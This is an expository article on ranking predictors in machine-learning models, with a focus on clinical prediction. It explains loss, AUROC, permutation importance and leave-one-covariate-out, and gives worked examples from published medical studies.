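# Ranking predictors in machine-learning models with permutation importance and gradient-based event attribution

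## Predictors, events and a model's loss

Research on predictor importance examines which inputs a machine-learning model relies on, and how heavily. A predictor, also called a feature or covariate, is one input variable, such as a patient's age, or one type of event, such as a diagnosis of diabetes. Researchers score predictors in three main ways. In permutation importance, they shuffle one predictor's values among patients and measure how much worse the model does. They can also leave the predictor out and measure the same thing. In event attribution, they use the model's gradients, which measure how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input, to credit single entries in one patient's record. The rankings help developers drop useless inputs and catch mistakes, and medical researchers often hope to learn about disease from them.

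Modern models don't directly provide such a ranking. In a linear regression, each predictor has one weight, which gives the change in the prediction when the predictor goes up by one unit. A neural network spreads that information over many weights, and each layer transforms the results of the layer before. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, count 11,301 adjustable numbers in a network with only ten inputs, one output and two hidden layers of 100 units. Most importance methods therefore change the input or the model and measure how the predictions change.

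### Loss, held-out data and AUROC

A predictive model is a function $f$ that takes a patient's predictors $x$ and returns a prediction $\hat y = f(x)$, for instance a blood pressure or the probability of a heart attack. Training means choosing the function's weights so that the predictions come close to the known outcomes of past patients. The loss makes "close" precise: it is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are, lower being better. When the outcome is a quantity, the usual choice is the squared loss:

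$$L(y,\hat y) = (y-\hat y)^2$$

If a model predicts a systolic blood pressure of 130 and the patient turns out to have 138, the squared-error loss on that patient is 64. One error of 8 adds as much to the total loss as sixteen errors of 2.

For a yes-or-no outcome, with $y=1$ for a case, $y=0$ for a non-case and $p$ the predicted probability, the usual choice is the log loss:

$$L(y,p) = -\,y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

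A predicted risk of 0.8 gives a log loss of 0.22 if the patient falls ill and 1.61 if the patient stays healthy. The model's loss is the average log loss over all patients. Counting right answers is a cruder measure. Wright and colleagues give the example of a sick patient to whom one model assigns a probability of 0.49 and another 0.51. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first model is wrong and the second is right, although their log losses on that patient, 0.71 and 0.67, hardly differ.

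A model's loss on its training patients is usually lower than its loss on new patients, because a flexible model can memorise the training patients. For example, a decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, can keep splitting until each training patient sits alone in a branch. Its training loss is then zero, but its predictions for new patients may be poor. Analysts therefore measure the loss on held-out data, which is data not used to train the model.

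There are at least two sensible ways to hold out patient records, by patient and by date. In *One Loss to Rule Them All*, Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026) assigned 291,702 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, to training, 36,463 to tuning and 36,462 to the final test. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained on events at a Toronto children's hospital up to the end of May 2023 and tested on later admissions, so the training data included the earlier history of some test patients. Splitting by patient shows how well a model performs on people who were not in its training data. Splitting by date is closer to how a hospital would use the model, training it on past records and applying it to next year's admissions, many of them returning patients.

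Medical papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, more often than the loss. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random case a higher risk than a random non-case. Suppose two cases have predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-cases have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The case has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average. The curve plots the share of cases above each possible cut-off against the share of non-cases above it. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) contains a short proof that the area equals this probability. If the cut-off is set at one non-case's risk, the height of the curve there is the share of cases that score higher. Averaging this height over all non-cases gives both the area and the chance that a random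 case outranks a random non-case.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so dividing every risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Their example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women it had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the sum of its predicted risks. A predictor that mostly sets the overall level of risk, and rarely changes who ranks above whom, will therefore look more important under log loss than under AUROC.

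Any of these measures also varies with which patients are held out. Wright and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on 270 heart-disease patients, holding out a different third each time, and got AUROCs of 0.93, 0.89 and 0.88. Given that variation, an analyst would need to compare the model with and without a predictor on the same patients to see that removing it lowers the AUROC by 0.01.

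### From a patient record to a sequence of vectors

The heart-disease data are a table with one row per patient and one column per predictor. Hospital and insurance records are lists of dated entries of many kinds, with gaps of days or years between them. Jing and colleagues write each of these entries, or events, as a time, a clinical code and, where there is one, a number. An invented patient might have a long-term blood sugar test (HbA1c) on 14 March 2016 with the value 5.9%, a diagnosis of sleep apnea on 2 May 2016 with no value, and another HbA1c test a year later. These are three events but only two predictors, because both tests are of the same type. A method that credits events will score the two tests separately, and somebody then has to decide how to combine the scores into one for HbA1c. This is a large job for real records. Those used in *X-FEMR* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026)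 had about 2,400 events on average, and the longest had 7,888.

PatientTPP, a model from the company Zephyr AI, is a convenient example because its list of predictors is short. Flamholz, Tracy and colleagues (2026), in *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients*, trained it on 426,039 histories of overweight or obese Americans, taken from insurance claims and electronic records. They used 45 diagnoses, 8 laboratory tests and other measurements, 9 medications and 3 demographic variables (gender, race and a form of age). They put each patient's dated entries into a sequence, mapping the detailed codes to broader concepts and rounding the dates to quarters of a year. Patients needed at least 32 events, not counting numerical readings, to be included in training, and the researchers cut sequences off at 64. These choices limit any later ranking, because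 a condition that is not on the list cannot get a score, however much it matters to patients, and two events in the same quarter carry the same date.

A network multiplies and adds, so it needs numbers in place of codes. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that stands for an event. In its simplest form it comes from a look-up table with one row per code, and training adjusts the rows along with the rest of the network's weights. *SurvivEHR*, a model of records from general practice, uses 384 numbers for each event. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning. What matters is that the code, the value and the date all leave their mark on the vector, and Huang and colleagues give an explicit formula for how this can happen:

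$$\mathbf e = E_{\text{code}}(c) + E_{\text{text}}(u) + \mathbf g\odot W_{\text{num}}\,n + W_{\Delta t}\,\Delta t + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The terms $E_{\text{code}}(c)$ and $E_{\text{text}}(u)$ are look-ups for the code and any attached text. The weights $W_{\text{num}}$ turn the number $n$, such as a laboratory value, into a vector, and a gate $\mathbf g$ scales each component up or down depending on the event. The last two terms represent the time $\Delta t$ between the event and the prediction, and the event's place in the sequence. Huang and colleagues measure $\Delta t$ in hours and take its logarithm to keep old events from dominating recent ones. Before a final rescaling, 30 days becomes 6.6 and ten years becomes 11.4.

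PatientTPP instead joins a vector for the event type and a vector for the date end to end, and adds information from a ready-made set of medical embeddings in which related diagnoses, tests and drugs lie close together. It sorts numerical readings such as HbA1c and body mass index into five bins each and passes them through a separate, smaller network. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of encoding a value such as a blood glucose result. One uses a single token (one unit of input) for "glucose, in this range", and the other uses one token for glucose and another for the range. The single token gave better predictions on 73 of 74 clinical tasks. It is also easier to explain, because the analyst has one score per event instead of two or more partial scores to add up.

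From the sequence of vectors PatientTPP estimates an intensity for every event type, which is the probability per unit of time that such an event will happen next. The model is a temporal point process (hence the "TPP"), and its loss is a relative of the log loss. If a record runs from time 0 to $T$ and has events of types $k_i$ at times $t_i$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \ln \lambda_{k_i}(t_i) + \int_0^T \sum_k \lambda_k(t)\,dt$$

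where $\lambda_k(t)$ is the intensity for type $k$. The sum is small when the model gave a high intensity to what did happen, and the integral grows with every intensity that the model assigned along the way, whether or not anything came of it. Take a single event type, one event in two years, and a constant intensity. At 0.5 per year the loss is 0.69 + 1 = 1.69. At 0.1 per year it is 2.50, and at 2 per year it is 3.31, so guessing too low and guessing too high both cost something.

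PatientTPP's measured performance depends a good deal on the test. Flamholz and colleagues hid the last six events of each test patient's record and had the model forecast them. It forecast 252 of 952 new diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of heart rhythm, with 205 false alarms, but none of the 419 new heart attacks. The researchers then averaged the forecast intensities into 62 numbers per patient, one for each diagnosis, measurement and medication, and trained a simple regression on them for each outcome. On held-out patients, the AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 across outcomes. An AUROC of 0.53 is barely better than chance, so a ranking of the predictors behind such a result deserves little attention.

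The same regressions show how easy it is to misread an importance chart. For heart attack, acute kidney failure was among the inputs with a strong positive weight. That input is PatientTPP's forecast of kidney failure, which the model computed from other events, and not a diagnosis in the patient's record. Finding out which recorded events raised the forecast takes a further step, and Flamholz and colleagues say that the link between histories and these weights needs more work.

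### What a score can be about

Some importance scores explain a single prediction, such as why a model gave a particular woman a 12% risk of stroke. Others measure which predictors the model depends on across a whole population. A predictor can rank high on one kind of score and low on the other. Suppose a rare disease affects one patient in a thousand, and removing it from the model raises the loss by 1 for each patient who has it. The disease may be the most important entry in those patients' records, but averaged over all patients it adds only 0.001 to the loss and ranks near the bottom. Scores for a single prediction usually divide up the predicted risk instead of the loss, because calculating a loss requires a known outcome, which a doctor does not have while seeing a patient.

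The other distinction is between explaining the trained model and explaining the world. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) argues that methods designed to explain a model can fail when researchers use them to explain a natural phenomenon, such as what raises the risk of a disease. A model may leave out a real risk factor because another predictor carries the same information, and it may rely on a quirk of one hospital's paperwork. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) combines the two distinctions, so a score can describe either the model or the data, for one case or for all of them.

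In *xplainfi*, a paper about a software package for population-wide scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish the fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the true relation between predictors and outcome. Studying the fitted model requires only that model and some held-out data. To study the algorithm, an analyst usually has to retrain it on several samples, since a different sample may produce a model that relies on different predictors. The true relation can only be approximated, using the strongest model available. Even exact importance scores for the true relation would describe only prediction, and Burk and colleagues note that importance does not imply a causal effect.

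### A model with three predictors

With patient records nobody knows the right ranking, which makes it hard to judge a method. A small artificial case is easier to check. Let

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + 0.6\,X_3 + \text{noise}$$

The three predictors and the noise each have mean 0 and variance 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, about what one might see between body mass index and waist size. $X_3$ is independent of both, and the noise is unrelated to the predictors. The model has learned the true weights, so its prediction is $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$. For a patient with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = -1$, it predicts 1.4. If the outcome is 1.9, the squared loss is 0.25.

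The model's average squared loss is 1, the variance of the noise, and no model can do better. A model that ignored all three predictors and always answered 0 would have an average loss equal to the variance of $Y$. That variance is 5.16, made up of 1 + 1 + 0.36 from the predictors, 1.8 from the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and 1 from the noise. Together, the predictors therefore reduce the average loss by 4.16. Permutation importance, leave-one-out loss changes and gradient-based attribution will each score $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. Since the model's weights are exactly right, any disagreement between those scores comes from the methods, not from poor training.

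## How permutation importance is computed

To compute permutation importance, an analyst needs a trained model, a table of patients with known outcomes, and a measure of performance such as the average loss. The model does not change at any point. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a popular Python library, sets out the procedure. In terms of the loss, it runs as follows:

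1. Run the model on the table and note its average loss, $L_0$.
2. Choose a predictor $j$ and shuffle its column at random, so that each patient receives a value from a randomly chosen patient. Leave the other columns and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the model on the altered table and note the new loss.
4. Put the column back, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles until there are $K$ new losses, $L_{j,1}$ to $L_{j,K}$.
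5. Average the new losses and subtract $L_0$.

$$I_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{j,k} - L_0$$

The analyst does the same for every other predictor and sorts the scores. If higher values of the performance measure are better, as with AUROC, the analyst reverses the subtraction so that a large score still means an important predictor. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no retraining. Shuffling each of 14 predictors ten times takes 141 runs of the model, including one on the original data.

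Most models need a value in every column, so an analyst cannot simply delete one. Shuffling a column instead keeps its average, spread and extreme values but removes its relationship with the outcome. It also removes the column's relationship with the patient's other predictors, which causes problems when predictors are correlated.

The patient from the three-predictor model with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = -1$ has a prediction of 1.4 and an outcome of 1.9, so the squared loss is 0.25. If the shuffle gives this patient an $x_1$ of −0.5, the prediction falls to −0.1 and the loss rises to 4.00. If it gives an $x_1$ of 1.5, the prediction matches the outcome and the loss falls to zero. Because a shuffle can lower the loss for a single patient, only the average over many patients is informative.

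### From random forests to any model

In the 1990s several researchers added random noise to the inputs of neural networks to see which ones mattered. The shuffling version comes from Breiman's 2001 paper *Random Forests*. Breiman trained each of 1,000 decision trees on a random sample of the cases, drawn with replacement. Such a sample misses about 37% of the cases, and these "out-of-bag" cases serve as held-out data for that tree. He shuffled one variable's values among these cases, ran the cases down the tree and saved its votes. After all the trees had voted, he compared the majority vote for each case with the truth. The variable's score was the percentage increase in the error rate.

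In one example, Breiman used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a forest that used only this vote had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest with all 16. In a second example, on diabetes, variable 2 ranked far ahead, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. With variable 2 alone the error was 29.7%. Adding variable 8 lowered it only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. The first paper on the method thus already showed that the highest-ranked variables do not always make the best subset.

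According to SAS's software manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and his co-author Cutler dropped the error rate as the measure in 2003 because it was too volatile when there are many variables. They recommended the margin, which is the probability the forest assigns to the true class minus the highest probability it assigns to any other class. Like the log loss, the margin changes gradually, whereas the error rate jumps at a cut-off.

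Nothing in the shuffling step requires trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, applied it to the inputs of the whole model, so that the method works for any function that turns predictors into predictions. They also defined precisely what the shuffling estimates. Draw two patients, $a$ and $b$, at random. Take the outcome and all the other predictors from $b$, but take predictor $j$ from $a$. The "switched" loss is the expected loss on such mixed patients:

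$$e_{\text{switch}} = \mathbb{E}\,L\big(Y^{b},\, f(X_j^{a}, X_{\text{rest}}^{b})\big), \qquad e_{\text{orig}} = \mathbb{E}\,L\big(Y^{b},\, f(X_j^{b}, X_{\text{rest}}^{b})\big)$$

Breiman used a single random shuffle, whereas Fisher and colleagues estimate the switched loss from all ordered pairs of different patients, or 43,890 pairs for 210 patients. When this is too slow, they split the sample in half and swap the predictor between the halves. An ordinary shuffle leaves, on average, one patient with their own value, which lowers the expected score by a fraction $1/n$, or about 0.5% with 210 patients. Using only pairs of different patients removes this bias.

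Fisher, Rudin and Dominici define a model's reliance on a predictor as the ratio $e_{\text{switch}}/e_{\text{orig}}$. A value of 2 means that switching the predictor's values between observations doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that switching leaves it unchanged. Breiman's percentage increase is also relative to $e_{\text{orig}}$, whereas most current software reports the difference $e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$. Within one model, the choice does not change the ranking, because the ratio equals 1 plus the difference divided by $e_{\text{orig}}$, which is the same for every predictor.

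The choice between a ratio and a difference matters when comparing models or outcomes. A ratio has no units, so it is the same whether a model predicts blood pressure in millimetres of mercury or in kilopascals. But it can become very large when the original loss is tiny, so the difference is safer for a very accurate model. For example, a rise in loss from 0.01 to 0.03 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.52 both give a difference of 0.02, but the ratios are 3 and 1.04. To use the ratio, Fisher and colleagues have to assume that no model under study has a loss of zero.

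Fisher and colleagues mainly aimed to study many models at once, because two analysts with the same data may fit different models that predict almost equally well but rely on different predictors. They therefore compute the lowest and highest reliance on a predictor among all models of a given type whose loss is close to that of a reference model. They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in it. A ranking from a single model does not show this range, and an equally good model might rank the predictors differently.

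### The scores of the three-predictor model

For a linear model with the right weights, the score has a simple formula, which Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derive. Let $w$ be the weight of the predictor $X_j$, let $\varepsilon$ be the noise, and let $X_j'$ be the value that a patient receives from the shuffle. Before the shuffle, the model's error is just $\varepsilon$. After it, the error is $\varepsilon + w(X_j - X_j')$. The new average loss is

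$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon + w(X_j - X_j'))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] + 2w\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(X_j - X_j')] + w^2\,\mathbb{E}[(X_j - X_j')^2]$$

The first term is the original loss. The second is zero, because the noise has mean 0 and is unrelated to the predictors. In the third, $X_j$ and $X_j'$ are independent and have the same mean and variance, so the expected square of their difference is twice the variance. Subtracting the original loss leaves

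$$I_j = 2\,w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$$

The model is $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$, and every variance equals 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each score 2 × 1² × 1 = 2.00, and $X_3$ scores 2 × 0.6² × 1 = 0.72. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the loss from 1.00 to 3.00. The factor of two arises because the shuffle both removes the patient's real value and replaces it with another patient's. $X_3$ has 60% of the weight of $X_1$ but only 36% of its score, because the weight is squared.

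The variance in the formula lowers rare conditions in a population-wide ranking. A condition that adds 10 points to blood pressure scores 50 if half the patients have it (variance 0.25), and about 2 if 1% have it (variance 0.0099).

Gregorutti and colleagues prove the result for any additive model, in which each predictor contributes through its own curve $f_j$. The score is then twice the variance of $f_j(X_j)$. A predictor that is harmful when very high or very low can have zero correlation with the outcome and still get a high score. The proof doesn't cover models in which one predictor changes the effect of another.

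The formula has no correlation term. $X_2$ carries most of the information in $X_1$, but both still score 2.00 because this model gives each a full weight. When a model splits the weight among correlated predictors, each score can shrink. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes a remedy for this problem.

Fisher and colleagues have a version that also holds when the weights are wrong:

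$$I_j = 2\,w_j\Big(\mathrm{Cov}(Y, X_j) - \sum_{k\neq j} w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_k, X_j)\Big)$$

For $X_1$ the bracket is 1.9 − 0.9 = 1, which gives 2.00 again. Suppose instead that training went badly and the model learned a weight of −1 for $X_1$, with the other weights correct. The formula then gives −2, because the model's loss falls from 5 to 3 after the shuffle. The model predicts better with shuffled values of $X_1$ than with the real ones. Fisher and colleagues note that models like this are usually not the best available. In practice, a large negative score is a reason to look for a fault in the model or the data, while small negative scores are common by chance for predictors that don't matter.

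### Choices that change a ranking

The scikit-learn procedure runs on either training or held-out data, but the results can differ a lot. A decision tree that has memorised its training patients has zero training loss, so shuffling any column it uses will raise the loss, even if the column contains random numbers. On held-out patients, the random numbers don't help the tree's predictions, so shuffling them leaves the average loss about the same. The scikit-learn manual therefore treats a predictor that matters on training data but not on held-out data as a possible cause of overfitting. It also has an example that adds two meaningless columns to real data on the Titanic's passengers. This is easy to do and worth copying, since there is little reason to rank a real predictor that scores no higher than a random column.

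Fisher and colleagues are less strict about using held-out data. They prove a bound on the error of the scores that holds for all models of a given type at once, which makes it feasible to train and score on the same data. The bound depends on the sample size and on how flexible the models are, so it is weaker for a large neural network than for a regression with ten weights. Scores from a poor model can mislead even when they are computed on held-out data. According to the manual, a predictor with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

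The ranking can also depend on the performance measure. Suppose that shuffling predictor A lowers the predicted probability of what actually happened from 0.99 to 0.01 for one patient in 100, while shuffling predictor B lowers it from 0.8 to 0.5 for eight patients in 100. Under log loss, A ranks higher, with an importance of 0.046 against 0.038 for B. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Under this measure, B ranks higher, with 0.017 against 0.010 for A. The order changes because log loss has no upper limit for confident mistakes, while the Brier score can add at most 1 per patient.

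The scikit-learn manual computes permutation importance for one model of diabetes data with three performance measures. Under all three, a blood measurement coded s5 ranks first, body mass index second and blood pressure third. Two of the measures are the mean squared error and $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. On a fixed set of patients, one is a rescaled version of the other, so they must give the same ranking. Only the third measure, the average percentage error, tests whether the ranking depends on the choice of measure. Under it, sex is no longer among the predictors whose importance is at least two standard deviations above zero.

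The measures diverge more on hospital data. In *Use of machine learning models to predict mechanical ventilation, ECMO, and mortality*, Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 10,378 COVID-19 patients and shuffled each input 100 times. When they measured importance by the F-score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found, the network depended most on oxygen saturation. When they used AUROC, blood pressure, age, body mass index and weight also mattered. The same shuffle could also improve the forecast of one outcome and worsen that of another. The ranking for ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, means little because only 15 patients needed it and the network identified none of them in the test data.

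The performance measure should fit the model's use. In *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) compare models that predict which of several events, such as death from cancer or from heart disease, will happen first, and when. Their default measure is a Brier score averaged over the whole follow-up. For a question about risk within five years, they suggest the Brier score or AUROC at five years. They also apply the same shuffles to every model, so that chance differences between shuffles don't favour one of them.

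Because every shuffle is random, software usually reports the average score together with the standard deviation over the $K$ repeats. More repeats make the average steadier, but the standard deviation reflects only the randomness of the shuffling, with the model and the patients held fixed. It doesn't include the variation that Wright and colleagues found in their heart-disease forest when they held out different patients. Sierra and colleagues get closer to capturing this variation by splitting the data into as many as five parts, retraining the model each time with one part held out, and reporting the variation between parts. They call the resulting intervals a rough proxy because the training sets overlap.

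### A ranking from a neonatal ward

Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *TabPFN-based explainable machine learning for predicting neonatal hyperbilirubinemia*, give a complete table of scores. They predicted which newborns in a Chengdu hospital would develop severe jaundice, defined as a peak bilirubin of at least 230 µmol/L. Their main model was TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had pretrained on artificial tables. They fitted it to 776 infants admitted from 2016 to 2023 and tested it on 210 admitted later, 54 of whom had the condition. They then shuffled each of the 14 predictors ten times. The AUROC before shuffling was 0.9991.

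| Predictor | AUROC after shuffling | Average drop | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of maternal diseases | 0.8725 | 0.1265 | 0.0187 |
| History of abortion or preterm birth | 0.9509 | 0.0481 | 0.0107 |
| Postnatal abnormality | 0.9629 | 0.0361 | 0.0099 |
| Birth-weight category | 0.9724 | 0.0267 | 0.0061 |
| Gestational diabetes or hypertension | 0.9832 | 0.0159 | 0.0042 |
| Lactate dehydrogenase, high/normal/low | 0.9885 | 0.0105 | 0.0023 |
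| Creatine kinase, high/normal | 0.9887 | 0.0104 | 0.0027 |
| Sex | 0.9917 | 0.0073 | 0.0018 |
| Delivery mode | 0.9945 | 0.0045 | 0.0006 |
| Gestational age | 0.9971 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |
| Birth weight | 0.9973 | 0.0017 | 0.0015 |
| Creatine kinase, level | 0.9974 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 |
| Preterm birth | 0.9976 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 |
| Lactate dehydrogenase, level | 0.9979 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |

The first drop looks off by 0.0001 because of rounding. The test set has 54 × 156 = 8,424 pairs of a case and a non-case. Shuffling the number of maternal diseases puts about 1,070 more of those pairs in the wrong order, compared with about nine more for the lactate dehydrogenase level. The top predictor is clearly ahead of the rest, while the sixth and seventh are practically tied. The last five have drops about as small as their standard deviations, so their order could easily change with another ten shuffles.

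A categorical predictor such as birth weight enters the model as several yes-or-no columns, one for each level. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the columns of each predictor together. Shuffling them one at a time would have created records of infants who were both under 2,500 g and over 3,500 g, and would have given a single predictor several partial scores. However, they gave the model birth weight both as a category and in grams, and the model can use either version in place of the other.

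The ranking in the table also differs from what a simple comparison of groups would suggest. Birth-weight category ranks fourth, even though it did not differ significantly between infants with and without severe jaundice in the full sample of 986. The levels of both enzymes did differ significantly, but they rank near the bottom. This is probably because the model uses birth-weight category in combination with other predictors and already gets most of the useful information about the enzymes from their high or low status.

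The AUROC is the weak point, because it is surprising that maternal history and routine blood tests would almost perfectly separate the infants who will develop severe jaundice from those who won't. This may be a result of how this hospital selects and codes its patients. Zhang and colleagues ask for confirmation at other hospitals, and until then the table is best read as a description of one model in one ward.

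### Records over time

Each predictor in the neonatal data has one value per infant, but a predictor recorded over time has many values, which can be shuffled in more than one way. Moorman and colleagues treated every time step of every vital sign as a separate predictor. With up to 100 oxygen saturation readings per patient, this gives 100 scores, each of which can be tiny because adjacent readings are nearly the same.

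Norgeot, Lituiev and colleagues (2018), in *Time Aggregation and Model Interpretation for Deep Multivariate Longitudinal Patient Outcome Forecasting*, predicted whether patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have their disease under control at the next visit. They divided each patient's history into three 100-day windows, matching the typical gap between visits, and kept the latest value of each variable in each window. To measure a variable's importance in one window, they replaced its value with one drawn at random from training patients' values in that window, repeated this 20 times, and recorded the relative change in AUROC. Recent windows mattered more than distant ones. Prior disease-activity scores mattered most, followed by prescriptions of the steroid prednisone. The test set had only 116 patients, so the finer details of that ranking are uncertain.

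Sood and Craven (2022), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, developed a more systematic method called TIME. It answers three questions about each predictor, using a different shuffle for each. To find out whether the predictor matters at all, they give each patient the entire series of another patient, for instance all the blood sugar readings in their original order. This keeps neighbouring readings together, unlike a shuffle of single time steps. To find out when it matters, they exchange only the part of the series between steps $k_1$ and $k_2$. For $M$ patients and $K$ shuffles the score is

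$$I_j[k_1,k_2] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\pi}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(L\big(y_i, f(X_i^{\pi})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(X_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $X_i^{\pi}$ is patient $i$'s record with that window taken from the patient whom shuffle $\pi$ assigns. To find out whether order matters, they exchange nothing between patients and shuffle the values within each patient's own window. Someone whose HbA1c went from 5.9 to 6.2 to 6.6 might then have 6.6, 5.9 and 6.2. A model that uses only the average will make the same prediction, and one that looks for a rising trend will not.

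TIME finds the important window by binary search. It looks for the longest stretch at the start of the series that can be shuffled with little effect, then for the longest such stretch at the end. The window is what remains between them. In Sood and Craven's tests, "little effect" meant less than 0.5% of the score for the whole series. Suppose a model uses steps 13 to 17 out of 20. The search first shuffles steps 1 to 10 and finds little effect, so it tries 1 to 15, where the effect is too large. It then tries 1 to 12, which has little effect, and 1 to 13, which has too much, and concludes that the window begins at step 13.

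Sood and Craven compute a p-value for each test by counting the shuffles that gave a loss no higher than the original, adding one, and dividing by the number of shuffles plus one. With their 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. They test the window only if the predictor as a whole passes, and the order only if the window passes. They also correct for the number of tests.

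They tested TIME on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 cases and 10 predictors, five of them relevant. TIME found 93% of the relevant predictors, and on average 4% of those it selected were irrelevant. SAGE, a method that averages a predictor's contribution over many combinations of the others, found 81%, with 19% of its selections irrelevant, and took about 40 times as long. These figures are encouraging, but the artificial data suit TIME, which assumes that each predictor matters in one unbroken window. TIME also needs series of equal length, so an analyst would first have to divide insurance claims with gaps of months or years into fixed windows, as Norgeot and colleagues did.

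### What happens to missing values

Shuffling a column that has missing values moves the gaps along with the values. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that accepts incomplete records directly, with a placeholder wherever a value is missing. The researchers trained it on ADNI, an American study of Alzheimer's disease, in which spinal-fluid biomarkers were missing for 70.1% of the records. When they shuffled a column, they shuffled the placeholders too.

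If all the gaps in one of these columns fall in the same records, a shuffle replaces a real value with another real value in only about 9% of records. In about 21% a gap replaces a real value, in another 21% a real value replaces a gap, and in the remaining 49% nothing changes. Most of the changes therefore come from moving the gaps. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues point out that the score reflects both the size of the values and which values are missing. Missingness can itself be informative, for example if doctors take spinal fluid mainly from patients they are worried about. To measure the importance of the values alone, an analyst could shuffle only among the patients who have a value. Padding raises the same issue, since Moorman and colleagues filled short series with zeros, so shuffling a late time step can give an oxygen reading to a patient who had no measurement at that point.

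Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues also took the unusual step of averaging the absolute change in each patient's log loss, so that improvements count as much as deteriorations. If two patients' losses change by +3.75 and −0.25, the ordinary score is 1.75, but theirs is 2.00. A predictor that the model uses but that has no relation to the outcome would have an ordinary score of about zero on held-out data. Its score with absolute values would be positive, because permuting it still changes the predictions. Their ranking is therefore closer to a measure of how much the model uses each predictor than of how much the predictor helps.

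Permutation importance was computed for seven models in three groups of participants, from ADNI, the American OASIS-3 study and the Australian AIBL study. Only four predictors were among the top 30 in all 21 combinations of model and group: the thickness of the brain's cortex at the left and right temporal poles, the gene variant APOE ε4, and age. This agreement is good evidence that their rank does not depend on one training run. The spinal-fluid markers could not have ranked in the top 30 in every combination because they were missing for everyone in OASIS-3 and AIBL. Shuffling an empty column changes no prediction, so their importance in those two groups was zero.

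## How leave-one-out loss changes are computed

An analyst computes a leave-one-out loss change by removing something and measuring how much the loss rises. Shuffling a predictor, by contrast, leaves a value in every row, although usually the wrong one. Removing a predictor such as HbA1c for every patient, or a single event such as one patient's HbA1c test of 14 March 2016, shows which inputs matter. Removing whole patient records from the training data shows which past patients shaped the model.

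### Refitting without a predictor

The most literal way to leave a predictor out is to train the model again without it. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, gave this procedure the name leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. It runs as follows:

1. Split the patients at random into two halves.
2. Train a model on the first half with all the predictors.
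3. Delete the column of predictor $j$ and train again on the same half in the same way.
4. Run both models on the second half and subtract the full model's average loss from the reduced model's.

In the general form that Burk and colleagues give for any loss, with $\hat f_{-j}$ for the model trained without predictor $j$, the score is

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big]$$

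Lei and colleagues used the absolute error as the loss. If a patient's blood pressure is 138 and the full model predicts 134 while the reduced model predicts 131, the error grows from 4 to 7, and the patient contributes 3 to the score. Each patient in the second half gives one such difference, so the analyst can compute a confidence interval for the mean or median difference.

Lei and colleagues tried the method on 200 simulated observations with 500 variables, of which only five affected the outcome. A lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, kept the five real variables and 12 others. They refitted the lasso without each of these 17 variables, one at a time, and widened the intervals to allow for 17 comparisons. The intervals for the five real variables were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were around zero. A second version of the method gives an interval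 for each observation, which can show where in its range a predictor matters. In a simulation with six predictors, one affected the outcome only when its value was negative, and its intervals were above zero only for negative values.

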